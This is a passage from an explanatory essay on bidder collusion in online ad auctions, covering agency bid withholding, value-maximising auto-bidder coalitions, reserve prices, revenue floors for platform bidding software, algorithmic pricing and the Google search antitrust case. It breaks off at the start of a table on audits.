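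A floor on total payments can make other advertisers pay for collusion among outside bidders. Suppose two auctions must bring in 8 in total, and competition would produce 4 in each. If an agency's clients collude and win the first for 1, the platform's agents can meet the floor only by making their own clients pay 7 in the second.

Bidders the platform does not train can make up much of a market. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019) used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions from 2014 to 2017 and found that intermediaries, mostly agencies, were involved in about 75% of the ad slots sold. An agency that switches to the platform's bidding software still decides which of its clients compete for which searches.

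### How an agency lowers the price by withholding a bid

In *Agency Bidding in Online Advertising*, Choi and Sayedi (2023) give an example in which advertisers A, B and C value a slot at 3, 2 and 1, and the platform runs a second-price auction. If all three bid, A wins and pays 2. If A and B use the same agency while C bids directly, the agency submits only A's bid, so A wins and pays 1.

The saving depends on which advertisers the agency represents.

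| Agency's clients | Bids in the auction | A pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 3, 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 3, 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 3, 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 |

Graham and Marshall (1987), in *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, state the general rule that a bidding ring gains only if it contains the two bidders with the highest values. A wins in every row, so welfare stays at 3 and only the platform loses.

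As in a second-price ring whose members take turns winning, B has no reason to outbid A, because it would have to pay A's full bid. *Bidder collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2006) proves more generally that a cartel that cannot control its members' bids can end competition among them in second-price auctions but not in first-price ones. An agency does not have this problem because it submits the bids itself.

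The practice is usually legal. Decarolis and Rovigatti explain that an agency is a separate company acting in its own interest, so US and EU law let it arrange its clients' bids as it likes. The practice could become illegal if the advertisers hired the same agency in order to fix prices.

However, an agency can withhold the right bids only if it knows which client is strongest. In another of Choi and Sayedi's examples, an agency represents a maker of men's shoes that bids 3 per click and a maker of women's shoes that bids 4. A maker of unisex shoes bids 2 directly. For a male shopper, the click rates are 90% for the men's shoes, 10% for the women's and 50% for the unisex. If the platform tells the agency the shopper's gender, the agency enters the men's shoes, which win and bring the platform 1 per showing on average. If the platform withholds the gender, the agency enters the women's shoes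 because their bid is higher. The unisex shoes then win, and the platform earns 0.40 per showing.

So withholding information is costly for the platform in the short run, but it may benefit the platform by leading some advertisers to leave an agency that keeps entering the wrong ad and bid for themselves. Choi and Sayedi find that withholding is worthwhile only when the information has moderate value. When the information matters a great deal, as gender does for these shoes, the platform loses too much by showing the wrong ads.

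### What agencies cost a platform

On pages with several slots, an agency can also affect the bids of advertisers it doesn't represent. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, give an example in which four slots draw 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks and five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Under competition, the generalized second-price auction (GSP) earns revenue of 96.

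Suppose an agency represents the first and third advertisers. It lowers the third advertiser's bid from 2.30 to 1.80, which saves the second advertiser 0.50 on each of 10 clicks. Because the second slot is now cheaper, the second advertiser has less reason to compete for the first and lowers its bid from 3.15 to 2.90. That saves the first advertiser 0.25 on each of 20 clicks. Revenue falls by 10 to 86, and half of that loss comes from the lower bid by the second advertiser, which the agency does not represent.

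The agency bids as though its third-placed client valued a click at 2 instead of 3, so a platform that inspected these bids would see what looks like ordinary competition among advertisers with slightly different values.

Decarolis and colleagues compare GSP with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction (VCG), which Facebook uses. VCG charges each advertiser for the value its presence takes from the others. In the example, the agency again reduces revenue from 96 to 86. But if the agency does not disguise its bids, it can do more damage under GSP, where it may push ads into the wrong order. If the agency has to keep the ads in the right order, GSP never earns more than VCG and sometimes earns less. Changing to VCG would therefore help some platforms, but not one that sells a single slot per auction, because both formats are then the same second-price auction.

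Competition between agencies is also an unreliable remedy. It reduces the platform's losses with some combinations of clients, but with others no stable set of bids exists, and the bids may cycle as they did in Overture's early auctions.

Decarolis and Rovigatti used 21 acquisitions and 2 divestments of agencies to estimate the actual cost to Google. These deals changed how many advertisers shared an intermediary within each group of related keywords, but each group was too small to have caused a deal. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. In markets affected by a merger, the index rose by 245 points on average, about as much as when two intermediaries with 11% each combine. They estimate that such a rise cut Google's revenue by 11.3%. Clicks became cheaper as concentration rose, but the number of keywords and searches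 showed no such link.

Withheld bids may account for only part of this. Agencies can also divide keywords among clients or bargain harder with Google. The estimate is also short-run and leaves out Google's later changes to reserve prices and the number of slots. But agencies have continued to merge. Localogy's *Will Omnicom/IPG Accelerate Big-Agency Declines?* (2025) reports Omnicom's purchase of Interpublic for more than $13 billion. Both companies were among the seven networks that handled most advertisers in the data.

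Platforms can also respond by offering advertisers bidding tools that let them bypass agencies. More bids are then subject to the constraints of the platform's training. But in the American Economic Association's summary of the research, Decarolis warns that these tools could also help platforms keep their monopoly power.

### Coordination among bidders that maximise value

The agencies in these models maximise their clients' profits. Auto-bidding software often maximises value instead, subject to a minimum return on ad spend. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies coalitions of such bidders. (This Guan is not the researcher behind MACG.) A coalition could consist of several advertisers that use one agency, or of one large merchant's campaigns, which would require no agreement between competitors.

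Under the coalition's rule, the member with the highest value in each auction bids as its software recommends, and the others bid zero. The theory assumes a long series of second-price auctions in which the members draw their values independently from the same distribution. The highest bid from outside the coalition, d, comes from another fixed distribution. Each member wants to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the value it wins.

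Let v₁ and v₂ be the highest and second-highest values in the coalition. The main condition is

Δ = E[(v₂ − d)⁺ − (d − v₁)⁺] ≥ 0

where E means the average and (x)⁺ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The first part is the saving when the coalition's two strongest members both value the slot above the outside bid. If their values are 3 and 2 and the outside bid is 1, withholding the second bid saves at least 1. The second part allows for overbidding. If the outside bid is 4 and the strongest member bids 5 for a slot worth 3, it loses 1.

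If the condition holds, coordination raises each member's value minus payment by at least TΔ/N on average, where N is the number of members and T is the number of auctions. This is true for any bidding program that never bids below value. The condition is also necessary, since when Δ is negative, coordination hurts every member under at least one such program. If all values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ is zero for a coalition of two and 1/6 for a coalition of four, so each member of the larger coalition gains at least 167 on average over 4,000 auctions.

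The result about value covers mirror-descent programs, a broad class of programs that multiply each value by 1 + 1/λ to get a bid. A program raises λ after paying more than a slot was worth and lowers it after paying less. In the long run, a coalition of these programs wins at least as much total value as the same programs would separately, whatever Δ is. If Δ is at least zero, no other way of coordinating does better. Members withhold bids that would compete with each other, and the savings make the return limit easier to meet. As a result, λ falls towards zero, bids rise without limit, and the coalition outbids almost everyone else.

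Guan, Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in simulations, running each one 100 times and averaging the results. They report value and surplus per auction, and the coalition's payments are the difference between the two.

| Coalition | Value, separate | Value, coordinated | Payments, separate | Payments, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar bidders | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.498 |
| Five dissimilar bidders | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.200 |
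| Four bidders, recorded prices | 0.620 | 0.928 | 0.660 | 0.773 |

The 0.800 in the first row is the average of the highest of four values, so the coordinated bidders won practically every auction and paid nearly all of the platform's revenue. That revenue fell by at least 41%, but from an inflated baseline, because the separate bidders paid more than their slots were worth. If everyone had bid truthfully, the platform would have earned about 0.667 per auction, and coordination would have reduced that by 25%.

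In the last row, by contrast, the coalition paid 17% more because it won many more slots from outside bidders. The paper doesn't report what those bidders paid, so the effect on the platform is unknown. The recorded prices, from the Chinese ad company iPinYou, also don't show who coordinated or what the slots were worth. The researchers drew the members' values at random from past winning prices.

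When bidders have different distributions of value, the guarantees cover only the coalition's total, not each member, so an advertiser that is rarely the strongest could lose by joining. The theory also assumes that outside bidders never adapt, although real rivals would probably respond to a coalition that outbid them almost every time.

### Reserve prices when bidders form a ring

A reserve price applies to every bid, whoever submits it. In the auction with values of 3, 2 and 1, a reserve of 2 makes A pay 2 even if the agency withholds B's bid. A reserve of 2.50 would earn more from A, but it would leave the slot unsold whenever A doesn't take part, even though B would have paid for it.

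Graham and Marshall show how a ring changes this trade-off. In their model, bidders draw their values independently from a distribution that the seller knows. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bidders compete, the best reserve is 0.5, regardless of how many bidders there are. If some of them form a ring, the best reserve rises with the size of the ring.

When all N bidders belong to the ring, the seller in effect faces one buyer, whose value is the highest of the N. A reserve of S sells the slot unless all N values are below S, so average revenue is

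S × (1 − Sᴺ)

which is highest when Sᴺ = 1/(N + 1). The table applies this formula and compares the results with competition.

| Bidders | Revenue, competition, reserve 0.5 | Revenue, ring, reserve 0.5 | Best reserve against ring | Revenue, ring, best reserve | Chance slot stays unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.484 | 0.699 | 0.582 | 17% |
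| 10 | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 9% |

With five bidders, the higher reserve recovers about half of the revenue lost to the ring, and with ten it recovers about two-thirds, but more slots go unsold. A ring of five facing the higher reserve leaves the slot unsold 17% of the time, compared with 3% for five competing bidders facing a reserve of 0.5. On a shopping site, each unsold slot also means lost sales for merchants.

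The platform may not know whether a ring exists, since rings try to hide. Under these assumptions, though, raising the reserve by mistake loses less revenue than failing to raise it against a ring. A reserve of 0.699 would reduce revenue by about 5% if the five bidders were competing, while keeping the reserve at 0.5 would earn 17% less than the best reserve if they were a ring. This comparison does not include the effect on advertisers who no longer get the slot.

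Graham and Marshall find that, with fewer than five bidders and evenly spread values, higher reserve prices leave members of an all-inclusive ring worse off than if everyone had competed under a lower reserve. Once the seller has set a reserve, however, each bidder still does better by joining the ring.

McAfee and McMillan (1992), in *Bidding rings*, prove that a cartel whose members cannot pay each other can do no better than submit identical bids. *Bidding Clubs in First-Price Auctions* explains that the members all bid the reserve price, and the seller's tie-breaking rule picks a winner at random. If A values a slot at 10, B at 6, and the reserve is 4, the platform earns 4 every time. But B wins half the auctions, so average welfare drops from 10 to 8. Members that can pay each other instead hold an auction among themselves first and send the winner to the platform's auction. An agency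 can often pick its strongest client without that first auction, because it already knows what its clients are willing to bid.

Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, show that procedures for registering bidders and revealing information can also block some kinds of collusion or unintentionally help them. For example, if a seller published every bidder's name and bid, a ring could more easily catch members who cheat. Even revealing only the winning bid, which is the remedy for collusion among Banchio and Skrzypacz's separate learners, could help an organised ring catch cheats.

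### Fixing what a group pays in total

A seller can also try to design payments that remove the gain from collusion. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, prove that in a large class of cases with risk-neutral participants, a seller can earn as much when participants collude as when they don't. One way is to fix the group's total payment so that no false report can lower it.

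Suppose A and B each value a slot at 10 or 6, with equal probability, and each knows only its own value. A second-price auction collects 10 if both values are 10 and 6 otherwise, an average of 7. If both always report 6, it collects 6. Under a fixed total, the slot still goes to the higher report, or to the winner of a coin toss if the reports match, but the payments differ.

| Reports | Second-price revenue | A pays | B pays | Fixed total |
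|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 10 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 7 |
| A 10, B 6 | 6 | 7.50 | −0.50 | 7 |
| A 6, B 10 | 6 | −0.50 | 7.50 | 7 |
| Both 6 | 6 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 7 |

Whatever an advertiser's value, its average payment is the same as in the second-price auction, so it still does best to report truthfully if the other advertiser does. If both report 6 regardless of their values, they still pay 7 in total, and they lose the chance to direct the slot to whichever of them values it more.

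This scheme would be hard to use for ads. An advertiser that reports 6 and loses the coin toss pays 3.50 for nothing, whereas ad platforms usually charge only for ads they show. The platform has to know the distribution of values to set the total at 7. The total also depends on both advertisers taking part, and an agency colluding on their behalf usually keeps one of them out. Che and Kim extend their result to cases in which only some bidders collude, but the rules must then ensure that each bidder outside the group does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report, and never loses by taking part.

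A revenue floor is similar to Che and Kim's approach in that both limit how much a group can gain by lowering its payments. At the floor, trained agents that share their total profit can improve their result only by raising GMV, much as A and B can gain only by giving the slot to the right advertiser. This is only an analogy, because Che and Kim were not writing about revenue floors.

The analogy is inexact in three ways. A and B owe the fixed total whatever they report, but a floor set as a share of GMV falls if GMV falls. A and B must also pay the 7, while a shortfall under a training constraint only lowers the agents' score, and no advertiser owes the difference. Finally, the fixed total applies to the bidders who might collude, whereas a revenue floor covers the whole market but can influence only the platform's agents, which may have to charge their own clients more to offset an outside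 ring's discount.

### Using predictions of who colludes

Platforms often have information about bidders beyond their bids, such as which agency manages an account. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) proposes an auction in which a program predicts, perhaps wrongly, which bidders are colluding. In its model, a seller has several identical items and each bidder wants one. The colluders act as a single bidder, can pay each other freely and see every bid.

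Collusion can reduce welfare as well as revenue in such an auction, where VCG charges each winner the highest losing bid. Suppose the seller has two identical items. Two colluders value an item at 10 and 8 respectively, and two honest bidders value one at 6 and 1. If everyone bids truthfully, the colluders win both items at 6 each and gain 6 together. If the second colluder bids zero instead, the price falls to 1 and the first colluder gains 9. Welfare drops from 18 to 16, and revenue drops from 12 to 2. The honest bidder who wins the second item is better off, so it has no reason to complain.

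A fixed posted price prevents the loss of revenue, but colluders can still make honest bidders win less often. If more bidders accept the price than there are items, the seller chooses among them at random. Colluders can improve their group's chances by entering bids from members who don't want an item at that price, then passing any items they win to members who do.

The proposed auction, Conditional-Posted Price (C-PoP), combines features of both formats. It sets one price using only the lower bids from bidders predicted to be honest, so that no honest winner can reduce its own price. It offers the items to those bidders first, then any left over to the predicted colluders at the same price. If the predictions are perfect, colluders cannot change the price or gain by bidding falsely.

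Kudva and colleagues simulated 110 bidders competing for 10 items, using two distributions of value. When 90% of bidders colluded, VCG's revenue fell to 49% of its level without collusion under the first distribution and 39% under the second. C-PoP with perfect predictions kept at least 93% under the first and 80% under the second.

They also tried labelling bidders by coin toss. The table gives each auction's worst result across three measures (welfare, revenue and the value that honest bidders win) and all levels of collusion, as a share of VCG's result without collusion.

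| Auction | Values spread evenly | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 49% | 39% |
| Posted price | 24% | 38% |
| C-PoP with coin-toss labels | at least 80% | at least 57% |

Even labelling bidders at random avoids the worst outcomes of the other two auctions. Accuracy still matters, because the guaranteed level of welfare falls as more honest bidders are labelled as colluders, though it is unaffected by the number of colluders labelled as honest. A platform that treated every agency client as a colluder would often mislabel honest bidders, since many of those clients may not compete with each other. Those advertisers would get only the leftover items, which might lead some to leave their agencies.

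The method also needs enough honest bidders. If the auction correctly identifies more of them than there are items, the price has a guaranteed minimum, which for a single item is the second-highest honest bid. In the auction with values of 3, 2 and 1, C is the only bidder outside the agency, so this guarantee does not apply. If another outside advertiser valued the slot at 1.50, the guaranteed minimum would be 1, half of what A would have paid if B had bid.

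## How high the revenue floor should be, and who decides

A revenue floor also limits what advertisers can get for their money. If total payments P must be at least η times total GMV V, then

V / P ≤ 1 / η

so the advertisers' combined return on ad spend cannot exceed 1/η. With η at 0.4, every 10 that they pay for ads can bring in at most 25 in sales, a return of 2.5. With η at 0.1, the limit is 10.

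### Upper limits on the floor

The cap applies only to the combined return. Suppose A and B each make 10 in sales through ads and η is 0.4, so they must pay 8 between them. The revenue constraint allows them to pay 4 each, which gives both a return of 2.5. It also allows A to pay 1 and B to pay 7, which gives A a return of 10 and B a return of about 1.4.

Sales are also not the same as profit. Let m be the share of the sale price that remains after a merchant has paid for the goods. If all merchants have the same margin, their combined profit is

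mV − P ≤ (m − η)V

Merchants with a 30% margin lose at least 10 on every 100 in sales when the revenue floor η is 0.4. If the platform also takes a 15% commission on each sale, they can break even only if η is 0.15 or less. When margins differ, a floor that suits merchants with a 50% margin may drive out those with a 10% margin, unless the higher-margin merchants pay more than their share.

Advertisers can also limit η through the return targets they give the software. An advertiser with a target return of T can pay at most 1/T of its sales. Suppose half of all sales come from advertisers with a target of 10 and half from advertisers with a target of 4. For every 100 in total sales, the first group can pay at most 5 and the second at most 12.5, so η cannot exceed 0.175 unless the split of sales changes. A high floor therefore favours advertisers who accept poor returns. To reach a floor of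 0.2, the program would have to give two-thirds of sales to the group with the lower target.

Guan and colleagues call η a reasonable take rate but do not give a value. A platform could start from the take rate that competition would produce, which it can estimate by replaying recorded auctions with truthful bids, or with paced bids where budgets are tight. If the estimate is 0.10, a floor of 0.08 would let the agents suppress at most a fifth of competitive revenue and leave some room for error. If competition then weakened and the competitive take rate fell to 0.08, a floor of 0.10 would make advertisers pay 25% more than under competition, while a floor of 0.08 would not raise their payments.

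### Minimum results for each advertiser

The revenue constraint protects only the platform. MACG's formal problem gives each advertiser that uses the software a separate minimum result, Fᵢ, set no lower than what it would achieve with hand-set bids. That baseline could be what the advertiser won in the past, when more of its rivals also bid by hand, or what it could win by hand now, against rivals that use the software. An advertiser deciding whether to stop using the software needs to know the second.

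Suppose the records show 100 clicks a day. If the agents have learned to bid low, slots are cheap, and the advertiser might get 130 clicks by bidding for itself. A minimum of 100 would then be too low to keep it on the platform's agent. If the agents compete hard, the advertiser might get only 60 clicks by bidding for itself, and a minimum of 100 would be higher than necessary to keep it.

The minimum also applies to results but not to their cost. An advertiser that used to pay 50 for 100 clicks could end up paying 80 for them if its budget and its limit on the price per click allow it.

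The program that Guan and colleagues trained does not include these individual minimums. It protects only whichever of its three groups of advertisers has the lowest score. Suppose one version of the program raises the three scores by 10, 10 and 1 points, and another raises each by 4. If total sales and revenue are the same, the rule ranks the second version higher because its smallest gain is 4 instead of 1.

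This rule protects small groups of ads. In the offline data, only 11% of ads were aimed at cart additions and 52% at sales, but a low score for either group counts equally. The rule does not protect individual ads. If one ad's clicks rise from 10 to 18 and another's fall from 10 to 4, their group gains 10% even though the second ad has lost 60%.

The worst-off group also may not be the poorest, because the scores measure improvement over Alibaba's older bidding method. The rule would help a group with large sales that has gained 2% before a group with small sales that has gained 20%.

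### When the floor and the minimums conflict

A revenue floor and a minimum result can each be reasonable but hard to satisfy together. Suppose A values two slots at 10 and 8, while B values them at 9 and 3. Each has a budget of 3, and B must win a total value of at least 3. Neither bids more than a slot is worth to it. The last column shows the highest η at which each arrangement can meet the floor.

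| Winner of slot 1 | Winner of slot 2 | Total value | Value that B wins | Highest possible payments | Highest η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 18 | 0 | 3 | 0.17 |
| B | A | 17 | 9 | 6 | 0.35 |
| A | B | 13 | 3 | 6 | 0.46 |
| B | B | 12 | 12 | 3 | 0.25 |

The first arrangement has the highest total but gives B nothing. The best one that meets B's minimum gives B the first slot and A the second, for a total of 17. Since payments cannot exceed 6, this arrangement cannot meet the revenue floor if η is above 6/17, or about 0.35.

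With η at 0.4, a total value of 17 would require payments of 6.8. The program could meet the floor by swapping the two slots, because a total of 13 requires only 5.2. But the swap reduces value by 4 without raising the most the platform can collect, which is still 6. B drops from 9 to 3, its minimum.

If B's minimum were 4 instead of 3, the swap would violate that minimum, and no arrangement could satisfy both conditions with η above 0.35. With the minimum at 3, the program could meet even higher floors by leaving the first slot empty and selling the second to B for 3, since MACG's rules allow an auction to have no winner. Payments would then equal 100% of the total value, but that total would be only 3.

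Either of two small changes can resolve the conflict. B could raise its budget to 4, so that the best arrangement could bring in 7, enough for a floor of 0.4, or the platform could lower η to 0.35. These remedies put the cost on different parties, and the platform can choose one without asking the advertisers. The platform might also never notice the conflict, because training with penalties settles on the best-scoring compromise even when the conditions are incompatible.

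### What a healthy marketplace means

Guan and colleagues say that bid optimisation should also "keep the ecosystem healthy". That phrase can refer to at least five outcomes, and MACG treats each differently.

| Meaning of health | What a platform would measure | Where it appears in MACG |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | GMV of all ads | Global objective |
| Revenue | Total payments | Floor in the formal problem, penalty in training |
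| Spread of results | Gains and losses of each advertiser | Lowest group score |
| Continued participation | Advertisers who stay, and their budgets | Individual minimums in the formal problem |
| Consumer prices | What shoppers pay for similar goods | Nowhere |

Improving one outcome can worsen another. In the two-slot example, giving A both slots produces the highest total, but B wins nothing and has no reason to stay. The same problem arose in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where a shared reward raised total sales at the expense of the merchants in group 2.

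Participation is also slow to measure. Suppose a new bidding program raises sales by 5%, but advertisers responsible for 8% of sales leave over the following year. Total sales end up about 3% lower (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.97). The live tests of MACG and MAAB lasted 15 and 5 days, too short to show such a decline.

A GMV objective can favour higher consumer prices. MACG treats the price of each item as given and counts the money that sales bring in. A pair of shoes that costs 50 and sells after 4% of clicks has an expected GMV of 2.00 per click, while a similar pair that costs 60 and sells after 3.5% of clicks has 2.10. If the click rates are equal, the objective ranks the more expensive pair first, although fewer of the shoppers who click would buy it.

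### When low ad bids make products cheaper

Sellers also pass some of their advertising costs on to shoppers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman study sellers' programs that learn to set both product prices and ad bids. Collusion on prices would hurt shoppers, but collusion on bids lowers sellers' costs, which may help shoppers.

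In Zhao and Berman's simulation, two sellers offer equally good products that cost 1 to make. Each seller uses Q-learning to choose among 15 prices and 10 bids. The page shows one sponsored product above two unpaid listings. A fraction θ of shoppers look only at the sponsored product, because searching further is too much effort for them, and the rest compare both products. Zhao and Berman ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of parameters. As a benchmark, they calculated the prices and bids that fully informed, competing sellers would choose.

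When every shopper compares both products (θ = 0), the programs learned to charge about 1.70, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47. This matches earlier research on algorithmic pricing. As θ rises, the sponsored slot becomes more valuable, so competing sellers bid more for it and raise their prices to cover the cost. The learning programs bid much less. A sale takes two clicks in the simulation, so bidding 0.05 instead of 0.20 reduces the cost of a sale by 0.30. Once θ is high enough, this saving outweighs the programs' tendency to keep prices high, and they charge less than competing sellers would.

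Zhao and Berman prove a related result, that above some value of θ, two identical sellers who collude fully charge less than they would if they competed. The colluding sellers bid almost nothing and choose the price that maximises their joint profit. That price falls as θ rises, because shoppers who see only one product are more likely to buy nothing. If all shoppers look only at the sponsored product, the collusive price equals the competitive price in a market without ads, which is lower than the competitive price with ads.

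The proof does not directly cover the learning programs. Zhao and Berman expect the programs' prices to fall between the competitive and collusive levels, and the simulated prices do fall in that range. Products also remained cheaper in further simulations where each seller used separate programs for prices and bids.

The platform in this model earns commissions on sales as well as ad revenue. When θ is high, lower product prices bring in more buyers, and the extra commissions can outweigh the lost ad revenue. A platform that protected only its ad revenue could therefore earn less overall.

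Zhao and Berman also tested how the platform might respond, with θ at 0.8. Raising the commission increased the platform's profit, although ad revenue generally fell. Shoppers and sellers lost part of their gain but still did better than under full competition at the same commission.

Raising the reserve price had little effect while the reserve stayed below the bids that the programs had learned. Once it reached those bids, the programs learned to bid below it, and the platform's revenue dropped sharply. This result depends on how the model treats unsold slots. If no bid reaches the reserve, the platform places one of the two products at the top for free, chosen at random. Each seller then has an even chance of getting the slot without paying, which makes bidding below the reserve attractive. In Graham and Marshall's model, by contrast, bidders who refuse to meet the reserve get nothing.

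A revenue floor could raise prices for shoppers by keeping merchants' ad costs up, the opposite of the effect low bids could have. Amazon's commission is typically 15%, so a merchant whose product costs 1 must charge at least 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 to break even. If the merchant sells only through ads and spends another 10% of sales on them, the break-even price rises to 1 / 0.75 = 1.33. Merchants with large margins might absorb some of the ad cost instead of raising prices.

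Zhao and Berman compared their prediction with Amazon data that they had not used to set up the simulation. From April 2024 to April 2025, they recorded the first page of results for 2,382 popular searches every three hours. They estimated search costs from the positions and sales of products. They estimated how common pricing software was by counting the products whose prices moved closely with the market average. The table gives the average product prices, in dollars, implied by their basic regression.

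| | Little use of pricing software | More use of pricing software |
|---|---|---|
| Low search costs | 30 | 33 |
| High search costs | 94 | 74 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and it remained when the researchers compared searches within the same product category. But the difference of 3 in the first row is well within the margin of error, and the data show only a correlation. Prices can also move together because sellers face the same costs or run promotions at the same time. Most importantly, the researchers did not observe sellers' ad bids, so they cannot tell whether lower bids caused the lower prices.

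### The platform's conflict of interest

A platform that sets the floor also collects the payments. If its software bids for competing advertisers, it can raise the price the winner pays by raising the loser's bid. In the auction where A values the slot at 10 and B values it at 6, A pays 6. If the software raises B's bid to 9, A still wins but pays 9. B is no worse off and may never find out. A sees the same result it would have seen if a rival had really valued the slot at 9.

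With η at 0.9, the revenue constraint would require exactly this bid, so the software that prevents underpayment could also make agents pay too much.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study a similar problem with auctioneers who cheat. They assume that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder can tell. They call an auction credible if the auctioneer still does best by following the rules. A second-price auction is not credible, because a bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 cannot rule out that someone else bid $99. They quote a 2017 trade report that described online ad sellers raising their price floors after the bids had come in.

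An auction that earns the seller as much as possible can provably have at most two of three useful properties when bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and only the winner pays.

| Format | One round of sealed bids | Truthful bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

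For truthful bidding to be safe, the price has to depend on the other bids. If the auctioneer collects all the bids at once, it can lie to the winner about what the others bid. An ascending auction avoids this because the auctioneer does not yet know how high the leading bidder will go, so a fake bid might make that bidder drop out. In a first-price auction, the winner can check the charge against its own bid.

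Some online ad auctions have to finish within milliseconds, so there is time for only one round. A platform that wants a credible auction in one round would have to choose first-price. But that protects only advertisers who know their own bids. If the platform's software bids for A, it can bid 9 in a first-price auction, and A will pay 9 under the rules. Auction theory assumes that the bidder and the auctioneer are different parties, which is no longer true when the platform bids for the advertiser.

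Other work on credibility has the same difficulty. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) considers an auctioneer who poses as an extra buyer to raise the price. It examines auctions in which buyers can send messages to all participants, which makes it harder for the auctioneer to tell different bidders different things. But B is a real advertiser and the bid of 9 is a real bid in its name, so a public record of the auction would look normal.

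Hiding the losing bids from the seller does not help much either, and a platform that calculates B's bid knows it anyway. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) studies second-price auctions in which the seller must not learn how far the losing values lie below the price. Under its assumptions, the seller's first useful question must be whether a bidder has the highest possible value, and a seller who starts from the top can manipulate the winner's payment without any bidder noticing. An auction that starts from the bottom and must end in a sale can be credible, but it reveals the losing values.

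*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction loses its credibility when the seller has private information about its own cost. An ad platform may well have such information, for example about how many shoppers an irrelevant ad drives away.

A platform has a reason to avoid being suspected of overcharging. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) notes that bidders who suspect it may bid differently or stay away. This restrains a platform less when its advertisers have few other places to go.

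### Ad prices in *United States v. Google*

On August 5, 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search and had used that power to overcharge for text ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote the opinion's finding that Google "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level". A price rise is profitable only if few enough advertisers leave in response, so the threat of leaving may do little to limit a dominant platform's revenue floor.

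Other slides from the U.S. Department of Justice quote testimony in the case by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who agreed that a monopolist could influence an auction's outcome by changing its algorithm. "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer," Varian said.

The court also found that Google's text ads had become worse for advertisers. Reports on which searches had triggered their ads contained less information, and advertisers could no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches related to its chosen keywords. These changes make it harder for advertisers to tell whether a higher price reflects real competition, and give them less say in which auctions they enter.

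These findings support the general concern that a dominant platform can use its auctions to charge more. They do not show that Google raised losing clients' bids or trained agents under a revenue floor.

The case was still open in October 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) set out the remedies on September 2, 2025, and both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search ad revenue with Apple and others. Google asked the court in October 2026 to overturn that finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly requested a hearing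 as soon as December 9. If Google's appeal succeeds, the 2024 findings on ad prices may no longer stand.

### The platform's case

Platforms have good arguments for some revenue floor. Ad revenue pays for the search engine, the predictions of clicks and sales, and the bidding software. Guan and colleagues argue that collusion would take away the platform's motive to work for the common good. If payments fell to almost nothing, the platform might replace the auction with fixed fees or stop offering the service, which would hurt advertisers too.

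Sellers in other markets also choose their own prices. Reserve prices and sales commissions take money from merchants too, and few people would call them cheating if the platform announced them in advance. A platform could defend a published revenue floor the same way. That defence is weaker if advertisers think the software bids in their interest and do not know that it also has a revenue target.

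MACG is evidence that platforms do not always use such a target to charge more, because its training score penalises payments both above and below the old level. In its live test, MAAB also brought the platform less revenue than competitive agents did.

But the penalty holds payments near whatever level the platform chose before. If the old method overcharged advertisers, MACG would tend to preserve the overcharge. Payments can also rise gradually. Suppose each new version of the software collects 3% more than the one before and then becomes the benchmark for the next. After ten versions, payments are 34% higher, even though each version stayed close to its target.

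In the formal problem, budgets and click-price limits cap what each ad that uses the software pays, but nothing caps total payments as a share of GMV. A platform could add such a ceiling, for example by requiring payments to stay between 8% and 12% of GMV, which would keep the advertisers' combined return between about 8.3 and 12.5. To charge more, the platform would have to change the band openly. A ceiling would also make the promise easier for advertisers to understand, since it guarantees them a minimum combined return. As with the floor, individual advertisers could still do much worse than the combined figure.

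Zhao and Berman also consider a platform that gives equal weight to its own profit and to the combined gains of sellers and shoppers. Commissions and ad payments then cancel out, because the platform receives exactly what the sellers pay. η would matter to this platform only through its effect on product prices, sales and who wins each slot. A platform that cares only about its own profit would also count the payments, and would tend to choose a higher floor.

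In the tests of NCB, the setting with the highest revenue had the lowest welfare. No technical rule can decide how much of one to give up for the other, so someone has to choose. At present, that is usually the company that receives the revenue.

### What disclosure and audits could check

Even if the platform chooses the floor, outsiders could check how it uses it. Different checks need different data, and each would miss something.

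| Check | Data needed | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
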